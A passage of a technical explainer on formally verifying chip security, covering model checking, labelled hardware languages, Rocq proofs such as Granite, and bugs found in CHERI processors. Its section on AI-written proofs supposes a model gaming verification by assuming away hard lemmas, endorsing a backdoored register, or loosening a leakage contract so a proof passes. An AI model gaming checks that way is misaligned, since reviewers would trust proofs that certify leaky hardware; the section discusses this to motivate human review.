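This counterexample is real because each row follows from the previous one according to the Verilog above. It is also an attack that an engineer can replay in a simulator. The compute unit has run for five cycles without a licence, and software can write 7 again.

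The stronger property from earlier, that total computing never exceeds four cycles per licence issued, fails sooner. No licence exists in this run, so even one enabled cycle exceeds the limit, and the violation appears in cycle 2.

A secret trigger like the 128-bit pattern described earlier wouldn't protect the debug write. The comparison with the pattern is part of the formula, so the solver can compute the matching value instead of guessing it.

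### Comparing two runs

To check noninterference, engineers usually combine the two copies of the design into a single circuit. Both copies get the same public inputs, but their secret inputs can differ. A comparison circuit outputs 1 if the copies ever differ in anything the attacker can see. The property to prove is that this output stays 0. This is an ordinary condition on every state, so bounded checking, induction and IC3 work as before.

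Without the debug register, one-step induction proves that the budgets in the two copies of the licence gate stay equal. With the register, the solver finds a counterexample in which writing 7 to it in only one copy makes the budgets differ a cycle later.

Two copies have twice as many register bits, so the number of possible states is squared. Taint tracking avoids the second copy. It gives each signal an extra bit that means "may depend on the secret" and adds logic to pass these bits along. If the taint bit of every public output stays 0 in every reachable state, the secret does not affect those outputs. The added logic must mark a signal whenever it can't rule out dependence on the secret, so it can raise false alarms. For example, the exclusive-or of a secret bit with itself is always 0, but a simple taint rule marks the output because the input is secret. For this reason, *SecIC3* describes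 the two-copy method as the most precise way to check information flow.

Duque Antón and colleagues found another way to use only one copy for most of their proofs. They prove that the processor never sends a request for a protected address to memory. That's enough for secrecy, but stricter than necessary, because a processor might fetch a protected word and discard it before it has any effect. In such cases they go back to two copies, using a method called Unique Program Execution Checking.

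### How large a design can a tool handle?

Formulas delay state explosion but don't eliminate it. A solver's running time may still grow exponentially with the size of the design, although real circuits are often much easier to solve than the worst case. Two recent lines of work give an idea of where the limit is.

*SecIC3* speeds up IC3 by using the fact that the system being checked consists of two copies. When standard IC3 shows that a situation is impossible in the first copy, it has to prove the same thing again for the second, so SecIC3 adds the mirror image of every exclusion. Standard IC3 also works by excluding combinations of bit values, so it needs two exclusions per bit, 128 in all, to show that two 64-bit registers are always equal. SecIC3 gives each pair of registers one extra bit that is 1 when they differ. Excluding the value 1 for that bit proves that all 64 positions agree.

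The table gives results for eight of the ten designs in the earlier timing tests, with the input constraints in place. Sizes include both copies of each design. The first time is for standard IC3 and the second is for IC3 with SecIC3's changes. Each is the shorter of the times from two open-source versions of IC3.

| Design | Register bits | Gates | Standard IC3 | SecIC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit multiplier | 530 | 7,926 | 2.7 s | 0.1 s |
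| Cache | 718 | 5,630 | 970 s | 44 s |
| Floating-point adder | 488 | 8,695 | 249 s | 45 s |
| Floating-point multiplier | 512 | 18,128 | 14 cycles only | 15 cycles only |
| Floating-point divider | 836 | 9,531 | 62 cycles only | 103 cycles only |
| Encryption enclave | 2,866 | 1,199,964 | 92 s | 1.9 s |
| Sodor processor | 4,004 | 51,063 | 1.5 s | 0.4 s |
| Rocket processor | 9,026 | 123,774 | 4.0 s | 1.8 s |

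A design's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The pair of Rocket processors has almost 18 times as many register bits as the pair of floating-point multipliers, but the tool finished the proof for Rocket in two seconds and ran out of time on the multiplier. It is also hard to predict which settings will help. One of SecIC3's options increased the proof time for the floating-point adder from 249 seconds to 1,925.

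Sodor and Rocket are both in-order processors, which start instructions in the order the program lists them. Fast modern processors work out of order, starting each instruction as soon as its inputs are ready, and need large tables to track the instructions in progress. Automatic proofs of this kind could not handle out-of-order processors until 2025, when *H-Houdini* reported the first one, for the open-source design BOOM. Houdini checks all its guesses in one large solver query, while H-Houdini splits the work into a hierarchy of small queries. It runs them in parallel, stores the answers and uses them to build an invariant for the whole design.

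H-Houdini identifies which instructions are safe, meaning that programs made only of those instructions never reveal secret data through timing. On Rocket, it took less than 10 seconds without expert hints, which the paper reports is 2,880 times as fast as the best earlier method. The BOOM variants took from 7 minutes for the smallest to 3 hours 19 minutes for the largest, with a little human help. The Rocket time isn't comparable with SecIC3's two seconds, because SecIC3 started with the allowed inputs specified, whereas H-Houdini had to find the safe instructions.

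Dong and colleagues looked into why IC3 does so badly on BOOM. IC3 found no proof for the smallest standard version of BOOM in 24 hours. They stopped another run after an hour and sorted the conditions IC3 had collected. More than 70% described how a single copy of the processor works, such as which table entries can be marked as finished. Most of these had no bearing on whether the two copies stay equal, which was all the proof needed.

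Their solution is to hide the inside of such components from the solver. The model replaces the reorder buffer, a large table that puts finished instructions back into program order, with a single bit that records whether the two copies of the buffer have received identical inputs since reset. Their outputs must be equal until the inputs differ, after which the solver may assign any outputs. The simplified model allows everything the real buffer can do and more, so a proof about it also holds for the real design. Some components need a more detailed rule, for example that an adder takes the same time whatever numbers it adds, and the tool proves each of these rules separately.

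With these simplifications, the smallest standard version of BOOM took 30 seconds to check, and the largest BOOM took about 15 minutes on 11 processor cores. Dong and colleagues compare the time for the largest with more than three hours on 160 cores for H-Houdini, a difference of at most 3 core-hours against roughly 500. Their method requires more work from the engineer, who has to choose what to hide, and the time still grows exponentially with the size of the processor being checked.

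Processors often run instructions speculatively, before they know whether the program will need them, and the results can leak secrets. It is harder to prove that a processor prevents these leaks, and the difficulty depends heavily on its design. Dong and colleagues added a circuit to BOOM that holds every speculative result of a memory load until the processor has confirmed the load. They proved that it works on all sizes of BOOM, taking under three hours for the largest. A more efficient circuit holds results back only from instructions that could leak them, but it has to track which values depend on which loads. They could verify this circuit only on a cut-down BOOM with four entries in its reorder buffer, and even that took 12.5 hours and several assumptions added by hand.

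The cautious circuit is easier to prove because it is designed to be safe even if the reorder buffer confirms instructions in the wrong order, so the proof doesn't have to cover how the buffer works. The licence gate's proof depends on even less of the processor. Its invariant involves only `budget` and `used`, so it holds however large or buggy the processor beside it is, as long as nothing else on the chip can write to `budget`.

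## Which other proof methods are there, and how much of the proving can AI do?

A model checker takes the existing RTL and searches for a proof automatically. Two other families of methods require more work from engineers. In one, they write the chip design in a language with security labels, which the compiler checks. In the other, they write the proof themselves, and a theorem prover checks every step.

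### Labels on signals

A hardware language with security labels marks each signal, and its compiler refuses any assignment that would let information flow where the labels forbid it. Two labels are enough for the licence gate: T for trusted signals and U for untrusted ones, which software can control. The rule is that a U signal must not influence a T signal. In the style of SecVerilog, a labelled extension of Verilog, the forgotten debug register looks like this:

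```
input [63:0] {U} bus;
reg   [2:0]  {T} budget;
always @(posedge clk) if (dbg_write) budget <= bus[2:0];
```

The compiler rejects the third line because it copies a U value into a T register. The compiler doesn't search for an attack or work out which states the gate can reach.

Replacing `bus[2:0]` with 0 wouldn't help, because software also controls `dbg_write` and could still determine when the budget drops to 0. The compiler detects this by giving everything inside an `if` the label of the condition.

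For secrecy, the labels are "secret" and "public", and secret signals must not influence public ones. This rule also covers timing, because RTL describes every clock cycle. If a multiplier's "finished" signal rises earlier for some keys than for others, the signal depends on the key and can't be labeled public.

Designers who used the early languages Caisson and Sapper had to rewrite their RTL from scratch, which *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) considers impractical. Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced SecVerilog, which adds the labels to Verilog itself, in *A hardware design language for timing-sensitive information-flow security*. Its labels can depend on the value of another signal, as *Towards a Flow- and Path-Sensitive Information Flow Analysis* (2017) notes. That matters because programs often take turns using the same circuit, so a wire may carry a secret in one cycle and public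 data in the next.

Ferraiuolo, Xu and colleagues (2017) applied the method to a commercial security mechanism, Arm's TrustZone, in *Verification of a Practical Hardware Security Architecture Through Static Information Flow Analysis*. TrustZone divides a chip into a secure world and a normal world, and software in the normal world must not reach the secure world's data. The researchers added features that a labelled language needed for a realistic processor, then used it to build a simplified multicore version of TrustZone. They report that the analysis was efficient and required only modest extra work from the programmer. The label rules also detected hardware vulnerabilities, including several found in commercial processors. The verified design was a research prototype, so the result doesn't certify any TrustZone chip on sale.

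*HyperFlow* (Ferraiuolo, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes a full processor that extends Rocket, the in-order core mentioned earlier, and has virtual memory, caches, branch prediction and a floating-point unit. Designers label only the inputs and outputs of each module, and the compiler infers the labels inside. Where a label depends on a signal's value, the compiler uses Z3, a solver that handles arithmetic as well as Boolean logic, to check that the assignment is safe for every value the signal could have there.

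The compiler rejected HyperFlow until its designers had removed several timing channels. One that surprised them was in a small buffer that holds writes waiting to enter the cache. The processor stalls when this buffer is full, so a program could learn something about the writes left there by a more secret program. HyperFlow now empties the buffer before switching to a less secret level.

With this protection, HyperFlow used 16.7% more logic than the original processor on a programmable chip and needed 12.4% more cycles per instruction on average. The worst benchmark, which mostly multiplies, needed 69% more cycles because the multiplier now always takes as long as its slowest case.

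Some of the extra circuitry is there only so that the design passes the compiler's checks. HyperFlow blocks floating-point operations on data that could leak through their timing, but it does this early in the pipeline, and the compiler can't relate the block to a stall signal several stages later. The designers therefore added logic that hides the stall signal in a case that never arises. A model checker could have proved that case impossible. *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures*, which uses such a symbolic method, describes label checking as faster but less precise, and writing the labels as inconvenient and error-prone.

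### Exceptions to the labels

The correct licence gate fails the label check too. `sig_ok` depends on what software puts on the bus, so its label is U, yet it controls when `budget` goes back to 4. For the gate to compile, the designer has to relabel `sig_ok` as trusted, an exception called endorsement. The counterpart for secrets is declassification, which relabels a secret value as public. Key storage needs declassification to release signatures.

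The compiler doesn't check whether the signature checker works, so the endorsement records only that somebody vouches for it. If an engineer endorsed `dbg_write` and the bus, the forgotten debug register would pass the compiler's check too. An auditor therefore has to examine every exception.

Ferraiuolo and colleagues limit what exceptions can do. In their language, only parties with authority over a secret can influence its declassification. The chip can endorse data only if whoever supplied the data could also read it, which prevents an attacker from passing off data they have never seen as their own. The compiler enforces both rules, but the security theorem guarantees observational determinism, the cycle-by-cycle form of noninterference, only for code without exceptions. Ferraiuolo and colleagues expect a weaker theorem to hold with exceptions, but have not proved it.

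HyperFlow's design code contains 38 expressions with exceptions. Half of them belong to instructions that declassify or endorse data for software. Two others cover a cache operation that may still be unfinished when the processor switches to a less secret level, where it could affect the next program's timing. Ferraiuolo and colleagues argue that nothing leaks as long as software flushes the cache before the switch. Relying on software in this way fits their threat model, in which trusted software manages the labels, but it wouldn't be enough for a mechanism that has to withstand a hostile operating system.

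Labels also can't express amounts. If the designer had typed 5 instead of 4 when loading a new licence, every label would still be right. A label check can show that software influences the budget only through the signature checker, but not that a licence allows no more than four cycles.

### Proofs written by people

A theorem prover can handle both kinds of claim. Rocq, formerly called Coq, is the one behind most of the work described here. It lets an engineer prove the licence gate's invariant without fixing the size of a licence:

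```
For every N, and every step of the gate from state s to state s′:
  s.used + s.budget <= N   →   s′.used + s′.budget <= N
```

The proof goes through the same four cases as before, and none of them depends on N being 4. The same short proof therefore covers a licence for four cycles or a million, provided the registers are wide enough to hold the numbers.

The engineer writes commands that tell Rocq how to build the proof. Some of these commands run elaborate search programs, which may have bugs. Those bugs do not undermine the proof, because the commands produce a detailed derivation, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step.

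For processors, the usual goal is refinement, which means that a much simpler specification allows everything the circuit does. The specification carries out one instruction at a time, while a pipelined processor works on several at once, each at a different stage. The proof therefore needs a rule for matching the states of the two machines. A common rule compares the specification's state with what the processor's registers will hold once it completes every instruction that is certain to finish.

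Suppose the processor is halfway through adding 2 and 3 and will store the result in register x1. In the specification x1 is already 5, while in the circuit it still has its old value. The two states count as matching because the addition in progress will write 5. The engineer proves that the circuit and the specification match after reset and that every clock cycle preserves the match. In a given cycle the specification may carry out an instruction, or none if the pipeline is stalled. This is also a proof by induction, but here a person has supplied the invariant.

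Kami and Kôika are hardware languages designed for proofs in Rocq. A design in either consists of rules, each of which makes one small change, such as moving an instruction to the next pipeline stage. Engineers can reason as if the rules ran one after another, although the circuit may run several in the same cycle. According to *Granite*, the semantics of Kami leaves out exact timing, so proofs in Kami can show that a processor computes the right results but not that its timing leaks no secrets. Kôika models each cycle, and a 2024 project used it to prove timing isolation between secure enclaves on a chip.

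These proofs are also modular. Engineers prove that a multiplier meets a short specification, then use only that specification when they prove the processor correct. They can swap in any other multiplier that meets it without changing the processor's proof. Theorem provers avoid state explosion this way because no step has to deal with all the details of the chip at once.

### Granite

Refinement alone doesn't protect secrets, because a circuit can use a secret to make a choice that the specification leaves open. For example, an ISA usually lets the processor decide after which instruction to respond to an interrupt. A processor that responded at once when a key bit was 1 and a little later when it was 0 would satisfy the ISA but leak the bit.

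*Granite* closes this gap with a leakage contract, a version of the ISA that also says what each instruction may reveal through timing:

| Instruction | What its timing may reveal |
|---|---|
| Addition | nothing about the numbers |
| Branch | whether the program takes the branch |
| Load or store | the address, but not the data |
| Multiplication | whether either number is zero |

The multiplier, for example, finishes after one cycle if either number is zero and takes longer otherwise. The proof compares it with a shadow copy that receives only the information of whether either number is zero. If so, the copy multiplies zeros, and if not, it multiplies two numbers whose bits are all 1. The team proved that both copies always finish in the same cycle, so the real multiplier's timing can depend only on whether either number is zero.

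The proof for the whole processor uses a shadow processor whose data memory contains only dummy values. Whenever a real secret might affect timing, for instance by deciding a branch, the shadow takes the answer from the list of things the contract allows to leak. Simplified, the theorem is:

```
There are L, D and W such that, for every number of cycles n
and all public and secret inputs:
  timing(RTL, n) = L(public inputs, leakage(ISA with D and W, n))
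  and the RTL's inputs and outputs behave as the ISA requires
```

L turns the permitted leakage into the timing that an observer sees on the processor's external wires. D determines when the ISA machine takes its next step and when it responds to an interrupt. L and D receive only public information, so neither can introduce a secret. W fills in values that the ISA leaves undefined, such as what is on a data wire while the processor marks it as invalid. W may depend on secrets, because whatever is connected to the wire is supposed to ignore the data while it is marked invalid.

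The team applied this to a four-stage pipelined processor with branch prediction, exceptions, interrupts and communication with outside devices. At first they couldn't complete the proof because the contract was missing a leak. When an interrupt arrives, the processor jumps to an address stored in a register called `mtvec`, so the value software writes there affects which instructions run next. The contract hadn't listed that value as leaked. Earlier work on software for the same ISA had also missed this, because working at that level doesn't require anyone to examine how the circuit responds.

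Another program checks software against the contract. It marks every register and every byte of memory as public or secret, follows the program through its instructions, and rejects it if a secret could reach a branch, a memory address or a multiplication. The team proved in Rocq that any program it accepts leaks nothing under the contract. They ran it on a compiled version of the Salsa20 cipher, with the key, the message and the other input data all secret. Combined with the processor proof, its approval gives:

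```
For every n and any two sets of secrets:
  timing(RTL, n, secrets1) = timing(RTL, n, secrets2)
```

An observer who records the processor's external timing in every cycle learns nothing about the key or the message. The check works on the machine code that runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

To produce RTL, the team used Quartz, a small hardware language they defined inside Rocq. They proved that the Quartz version of the processor behaves the same as their original model, then used a 200-line program to print it as SystemVerilog. That printer is part of the trusted computing base. The team wanted to verify it but knew of no formal definition of SystemVerilog that covered enough of the language. The proof also relies on an idealised model of memory, the definition of what an attacker can observe, and Rocq's kernel. Anyone who uses the processor theorem for other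 software must also trust the contract, which is about 700 lines long, but doesn't need to read the processor's design.

The paper reports that writing and proving the software check took about two days, and adding branch prediction took less than one. But it doesn't give the total effort for the processor, and experts who already had the main proof made these additions. When they verified a second processor with a different structure, they could keep the specification but needed a largely different top-level proof.

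The processor is also simple by commercial standards. It runs a single thread and supports only some of RISC-V's instructions, and its programs can't modify themselves. The team converted it into a configuration for a programmable chip but hasn't tested it as part of a larger system.

### How the methods compare

| | Model checking | Labelled languages | Theorem provers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for people | Property, assumptions, often invariants | Labels, exceptions, changes to satisfy the compiler | Specification and most of the proof |
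| Example of a large design | BOOM, an out-of-order core | HyperFlow, a full in-order core | Granite's four-stage core |
| Typical result | One property of one design | No forbidden flows, apart from exceptions | Correct results and limited leakage for every program |
| Must be trusted | Property, assumptions, solver, translation from RTL | Labels, exceptions, compiler | Theorem statement, kernel, translation to Verilog |

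Proof methods that can handle larger designs tend to give weaker guarantees. Model checkers have handled the most complex processors, but *Granite* points out that studies of timing leaks with these tools usually assume that the processor computes correctly and that no interrupts occur. A bug in the processor could make the first assumption false, so one still has to trust the whole design.

The methods also differ in how much checking code users must trust. Ferraiuolo and colleagues' labelled language adds 13,000 lines to an existing language, mostly for the label checks, and also depends on Z3. A bug in either could let a bad design through. In Rocq, a bug in the code that searches for proofs can't do that, because the kernel checks the resulting proof.

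Combining the methods would make sense for a limit on use. Labels could show, across a large chip, that only the signature checker can influence the budget. A model checker or theorem prover could then prove the exact limit for the small circuit that does the counting.

### What can AI write?

An AI system can write any part of a proof that a program checks afterwards, even if the AI is often wrong. As with Houdini's guesses, a mistake wastes computing time but can't lead to a false proof.

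Most of a Granite proof is like this. A language model could write L, D and W, the rule for matching the processor with the ISA, and all the proof commands. *Granite* says a badly chosen D would lead to "simply a failure to prove the theorem". The same is true of the processor itself, so an AI system could write that too. Humans would still have to read the contract, the models of memory and the attacker, and the printer, but that is far less to read than the processor and its proof.

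This division works only if the AI system can't change what it is supposed to prove. Rocq lets users assume a statement without proving it, so a model could finish a difficult proof by assuming the difficult part. Rocq can list every such assumption behind a theorem, and a reviewer should always check that list. In a labelled language, a model told to make the licence gate compile could take a similar shortcut by endorsing the debug register, and the compiler would accept the endorsement.

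Language models can also write the properties themselves, but it is much harder to tell whether they have succeeded. A solver can confirm that a property is true of the design, but not that it is useful. For example, `budget <= 7` is true of any three-bit register. Worse, a model that reads faulty RTL may describe the fault as if it were intended. For the gate with the forgotten debug register, it might write that `budget` takes the last three bits of the bus after every debug write. The solver would prove this property, and the specification would then include the backdoor.

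The value of an AI system's success rate therefore depends on who or what checked the results. If a model writes proofs for 100 fixed theorems and Rocq's kernel accepts 80 of them, the model has proved 80 theorems. But when a model writes 100 properties itself, the fact that 80 hold is little evidence that the design is secure, and another language model's judgment of the properties is even weaker evidence. A better test is to plant known flaws in the design and count how many the properties catch.

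Granite's mistake with `mtvec` shows why a person has to approve changes to the specification. The proof failed, and the right response was to add a leak to the contract. An AI system might respond to every failed proof this way. If the processor's additions took longer for some numbers than for others, the AI could add a line to the contract saying that additions may reveal their operands, and the proof would succeed. With Salsa20, the software check would expose this change, because it would now reject the cipher for adding secret values. But if nobody ran such a check, the processor would still leak despite its valid proof.

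## What have proofs on real processors found?

Two teams examined the same CHERI processor with different methods and found different flaws. CHERI's restricted pointers are called capabilities. Each capability has an address, bounds, permissions and a one-bit tag that marks it as valid. Software can't set the tag directly. The processor starts with a few root capabilities, and programs derive all others from them. If a program tries to widen a capability, the processor clears its tag, leaving ordinary data that gives no access to memory. The rule against widening is called monotonicity, and all of CHERI's memory protection depends on it.

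The ISA proofs mentioned earlier took three to four person-years and cover CHERI-MIPS and Morello, a prototype that Arm released in 2022. Researchers used theorem provers to show that the security rules follow from the instruction descriptions. The work helped uncover security problems in the ISAs, but it didn't examine any circuit.

Designers compress capabilities to save memory, which adds another way for circuits to go wrong. CHERIoT, Microsoft's version of CHERI for small 32-bit devices, stores each bound as nine bits, with an exponent shared between the two bounds. The processor fills in the missing upper bits from the capability's address. For example, if the exponent is 0, the stored bounds are 16 and 32, and the address is 21, the capability covers addresses 16 to 31. If a program could change only the address, to 533, the same stored bounds would mean 528 and 544, and the program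 would gain access to memory it never had. So whenever an address changes, a CHERIoT processor must check whether the bounds would move, and clear the tag if they would.

### Checking circuits against the CHERI ISA

Gao and Melham (2021), in *End-to-End Formal Verification of a RISC-V Processor Extended with Capability Pointers*, verified the RTL of CHERI-Flute, a 64-bit in-order processor with a five-stage pipeline, against its ISA description. The description is written in Sail, a language for specifying instruction sets, and at the time no tool could turn Sail into properties for a model checker. Gao and Melham translated the parts they needed by hand, producing more than 1,000 lines of supporting code and almost 100 properties for over 80 CHERI instructions. The proofs finish within two hours on a 24-core machine.

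A CHERI instruction can fail in more than a dozen ways, for example because the tag is missing or the address is out of bounds. Specifying the correct outcome of every failure would have taken too long. Gao and Melham instead proved that whenever an instruction completes successfully, it has passed all its checks and produced the result that the ISA prescribes. A processor that let a forbidden access through would violate this property, because it would complete an instruction that had failed a check. The property does not rule out a processor that blocks the access but leaves its registers in the wrong state.

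Most instructions passed. One that failed, for unsealing capabilities, didn't check a permission bit. Another bug caused a function that changes a capability's address to wrongly clear the tag in a rare case. The designers had developed this function by trial and error with two random-testing tools, neither of which found the bug. Their first patch mishandled another rare case, which the model checker also found. Gao and Melham then redesigned the function and proved it correct before the designers accepted it.

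The solver also found runs in which faulty memory returned a corrupted capability to the processor. Gao and Melham suggested that the processor check capabilities as it loads them, but the designers declined because the check could make memory faults harder to debug. The proof therefore assumes that memory never returns a corrupted capability. This assumption excludes RowHammer attacks, in which software causes the corruption.

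In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) removed the translation bottleneck by writing a compiler from Sail to SystemVerilog. They could then also cover failing instructions, interrupts and the ordinary RISC-V instructions. They proved that if the processor and the ISA description start in the same state, they produce the same endless sequence of memory reads and writes, although the ISA doesn't specify when each one happens. They also proved that the processor never freezes, provided that memory responds within ten cycles and an interrupt arrives in time whenever the processor waits for one.

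Ploix and colleagues found about 30 bugs, four of which they say break monotonicity. The design was still early in development when they started, and they expect intensive simulation would have caught some of the others. One of the serious bugs was a simple overflow in the bounds check. The processor compared the requested address with t − w, where t is the capability's upper bound and w is the number of bytes requested. When t is 0 and w is 4, the result wraps around to 2^32 − 4, and almost every address is below that.

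Two others needed an unlucky coincidence of events:

- The processor correctly recognised a malformed load instruction as illegal, but still sent the load to memory. If the reply arrived just as another instruction finished, the circuit merged the two results with a bitwise OR. The merged capability had a new address that no circuit had checked, so its bounds could move.
- When a program jumps outside its bounds, the processor raises an exception only after memory has answered the fetch. If a hardware interrupt arrived in between, the processor saved the program's capability with the forbidden address already in it. The designers had left out the check at this point because they believed that such an address could never occur there.

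The team also verified the original Ibex, which doesn't support capabilities and had already been extensively tested. They found two bugs and consider neither serious. In one, an instruction changes the memory-protection settings, but the processor still checks the next instruction against the old settings.

Even this proof leaves out parts of the chip. It assumes that the chip never enters debug mode and that memory bus errors never occur. It doesn't check the debug registers or performance counters, or conclusively prove that multiplication and division give correct results. It also assumes that memory returns only well-formed capabilities, which a faulty DMA device could violate. These exclusions make sense for a comparison with an ISA that doesn't describe the excluded features, but someone looking for a way around a licence gate would probably start with the debug features. Rosemeyer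 (2025), in *Formal Verification of Capability-Safety in the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, has since used the verified RTL to prove properties of operating-system code.

### The same processor without its ISA

Duque Antón and colleagues verified CHERIoT-Ibex directly against the goals of secrecy and integrity. Their properties use the freely chosen protected address introduced earlier, called x here. All four start from the assumption that no capability available to the attacker's task covers x:

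| Property | What must follow |
|---|---|
| Integrity | The processor sends no write request to x in this cycle |
| Confidentiality | The processor sends no read request to x in this cycle |
| Monotonicity | In the next cycle, there is still no capability that covers x |
| Unique Program Execution Checking (UPEC) | The contents of x don't affect any register that software can see |

The monotonicity property makes the shared assumption an invariant, so the integrity and confidentiality properties apply in every cycle, however long the task runs.

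This version of monotonicity is weaker than CHERI's own. It allows a single capability to grow to cover more memory if the task could already reach that memory through another capability. The weaker version is easier to state and still sufficient, because an attacker gains nothing from a second route to memory the task can already reach. The guarantee ends when the task passes control to the trusted operating system.

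Duque Antón and colleagues spent most of their attempts listing the 40 places that can hold a capability, but they also found two real bugs. The first was in the input pin that turns CHERI protection on. According to the setup guide, the pin was on when its voltage was low, but in the RTL it was on when the voltage was high. An engineer who followed the guide would have switched all the protection off. The circuit was internally consistent, so the developers corrected the guide.

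The second bug was in the instruction that stores a capability. Storing one takes two memory writes, and the processor checked only the address of the first. A program could therefore write past the end of its permitted memory. The developers found this bug independently at about the same time. Ploix and colleagues believe it is the same bug as the overflow they reported, although the two papers explain the cause differently.

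After the second fix, the integrity proof passed in seven minutes, and so did the confidentiality proof for data. The confidentiality check for instructions failed because the processor sometimes fetched instructions from outside the task's bounds, though an exception cancelled them before they ran. It remained unclear whether a program could learn anything from a word that the processor fetched and then discarded.

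### How a correct processor leaks secrets

*Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking* (Fadiheh, Stoffel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of such a leak in a simple in-order processor. A program tries to load a secret from a protected address, and its next instruction uses the loaded value as an address.

1. The cache already holds a copy of the secret, because the operating system used it recently. To save time, the processor forwards this copy straight to the second instruction.
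2. One cycle later, the protection circuit reports the illegal access. The processor cancels both instructions, so the program's registers contain no trace of the secret.
3. In the meantime, the second instruction has requested the address given by the secret. The cache doesn't have the data, so it fetches the data from main memory.
4. The program times its own memory accesses to find out which part of the cache has changed. This depends on the address, and so on the secret.

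The leak disappears if the cache also cancels its fetch when the exception occurs. The processor computes correct results and blocks the illegal load with or without this change. Cancelling the fetch takes extra circuitry and testing, so a designer who doesn't know about the attack has no reason to add it.

Meltdown, a 2018 attack, used a similar trace in the cache but relied on out-of-order execution. Fadiheh and colleagues showed that an attack called Orc works on an in-order processor, a simpler design that many people had concluded was safe after Meltdown. Orc exploits a delay when a program reads from an address while the cache is still writing to it.

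Ploix and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with an ISA, such as theirs, can't find these leaks. UPEC instead uses the two-copy method, with copies that differ only in the secret. The name refers to the goal that the program should execute in one unique way, whatever the secret is. For CHERI, the property is:

```
Assume at cycle t:
  no capability of the attacker's task covers x
  the two copies are equal, except for the contents of x
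Prove at cycle t + k:
  all registers visible to software are equal in both copies
```

The confidentiality formula given earlier required every register in the processor to stay equal. UPEC lets hidden buffers differ, so it can accept a processor that fetches a protected word and discards it with no visible effect. It still detects timing leaks, because a copy that falls behind will eventually differ in a visible register. A difference in a hidden buffer is only a warning that the secret has entered the processor and might go further.

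The solver found a leak in CHERIoT-Ibex in 31 minutes. An attacker jumps to a protected address, which starts a race between the fetched instruction and the exception that cancels it. Two bits of the fetched word determine whether the cancellation comes slightly later. The attacker can read those two bits at any protected address by timing the event. A performance counter also reveals them. Duque Antón and colleagues changed the processor so that illegally fetched words never enter it, and the UPEC property then passed in 18 minutes.

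A leak of two bits per word is small. A 128-bit key fills four 32-bit words, so an attacker who could read only two bits of each would learn 8 bits and still have 2^120 keys to try. But even this small leak was unintended, in a three-stage processor built for security, and the size of such a leak depends largely on chance.

A timing leak can also let software bypass a mechanism without writing to protected memory. Suppose the licence gate's signature checker used a secret key that it shared with the issuer. A program that learned the key from the timing leak could make its own licences, and each would set `sig_ok` to 1. As with replayed licences, the proof that `used` never exceeds 4 would still be correct. Public-key signatures avoid this problem because the chip stores only a public key. Attestation can't avoid it this way, because a chip needs a private key to sign reports about its own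 use, and software that extracts the key can sign false reports.

### Secrets that software never sees

Sequestered Encryption, the design in *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures*, gives software only encrypted versions of the secret data. To add two secret numbers, a program sends both ciphertexts to a small block inside the processor. The block decrypts them with a key that never leaves it, adds them, and encrypts the result together with a fresh 64-bit random number, so the same sum looks different each time.

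The prototypes have 14 secure instructions, none of which branches or accesses memory, because doing either would reveal something about the data. Instead of an "if", the programmer uses an instruction that picks one of two encrypted values based on an encrypted condition.

The team first proved by hand that no program can leak a secret as long as each instruction outputs only encrypted values and takes the same time whatever the data. No theorem prover has checked this proof, which extends the guarantee from single instructions to all programs. The team then used the commercial tool JasperGold to check whether the RTL meets the two requirements on instructions.

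An ordinary information-flow check would reject even a correct design, because a ciphertext depends on the secret it encrypts. The team therefore replaced each finished ciphertext with a free input, which removes that dependence. This is a form of declassification, and it relies on the encryption being strong enough that a finished ciphertext reveals nothing. An unfinished ciphertext still depends on the secret, so the tool can detect a circuit that releases data before encryption finishes.

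They tested this on three designs they believed to be secure and four with deliberate flaws:

| Design | Register bits | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,544 | secure | 0.1 s |
| Smaller encryption unit | 1,412 | secure | 0.1 s |
| With a cache for decrypted values | 12,784 | secure | 0.1 s |
| Releases partly encrypted data | 1,412 | leak found | 109.4 s |
| Multiplies by zero faster | 6,737 | leak found | 63.3 s |
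| Caches positive and negative results separately | 12,752 | leak found | 402.4 s |
| Decryption time depends on the key | 4,328 | leak found | 0.1 s |

The secure designs took so little time to check because the tool only had to inspect the wiring. Once the finished ciphertexts were cut off, no path remained from the secrets to the outputs. With a flawed design, the tool usually had to search for a run that shows the leak.

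The flaw with separate caches leaks only one bit at a time, but an attacker can use it to recover a whole secret. The attacker can tell from the timing which cache a result went into, and so whether the result is positive or negative. If the attacker subtracts a chosen number from the secret, the sign reveals which of the two is larger. By choosing each number to halve the remaining range, the attacker could find a 64-bit secret in about 64 comparisons.

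The proof assumes that the random number generator and key exchange method work correctly. It also doesn't cover integrity, which a usage limit would need. Even if software can't read an encrypted usage counter, it can save an old ciphertext and restore it later, as with the licence record in flash memory described earlier.

### Two programs, two machines

Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues (2024), in *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, define isolation by comparing a shared chip with separate computers. An enclave in their work is a program with its own protected memory, rather than a hardware block. Their chip has two pipelined RISC-V cores that share a memory. It is secure if nobody on the outside could distinguish it from two machines with no connection between them. Leaving out the switches from one enclave to another, the property is:

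```
There are separate machines M1 and M2, each started
with only its own enclave's data, such that
for every outside world and every cycle n:
  output(chip, n) = combine(output(M1, n), output(M2, n))
```

Here `combine` takes the output for each device from the enclave that currently owns it. M1 never receives anything from the second enclave, so nothing the second enclave does can change what M1 outputs or when. The definition doesn't mention caches, memory queues or any other route for a leak, so it also excludes leaks that nobody has thought of yet.

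In the definition, when a core switches to another enclave, the old machine is replaced by a new one that receives only a short list of items, such as its own memory and the contents of the general-purpose registers. If the real chip carries anything else over, such as a cached value, the proof fails. To meet this standard, the chip empties its pipeline and caches at every switch, and the two cores take turns accessing the shared memory whether or not they both need it.

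The proof doesn't require the cores to compute correctly. If the real core adds two numbers wrongly, M1 can add them wrongly in the same way, and the outputs still match. This made the design easier to change. Adding a better branch predictor took about a day and required no changes to the Rocq proof. Adding caches took three to four weeks and about 4,700 more lines of proof.

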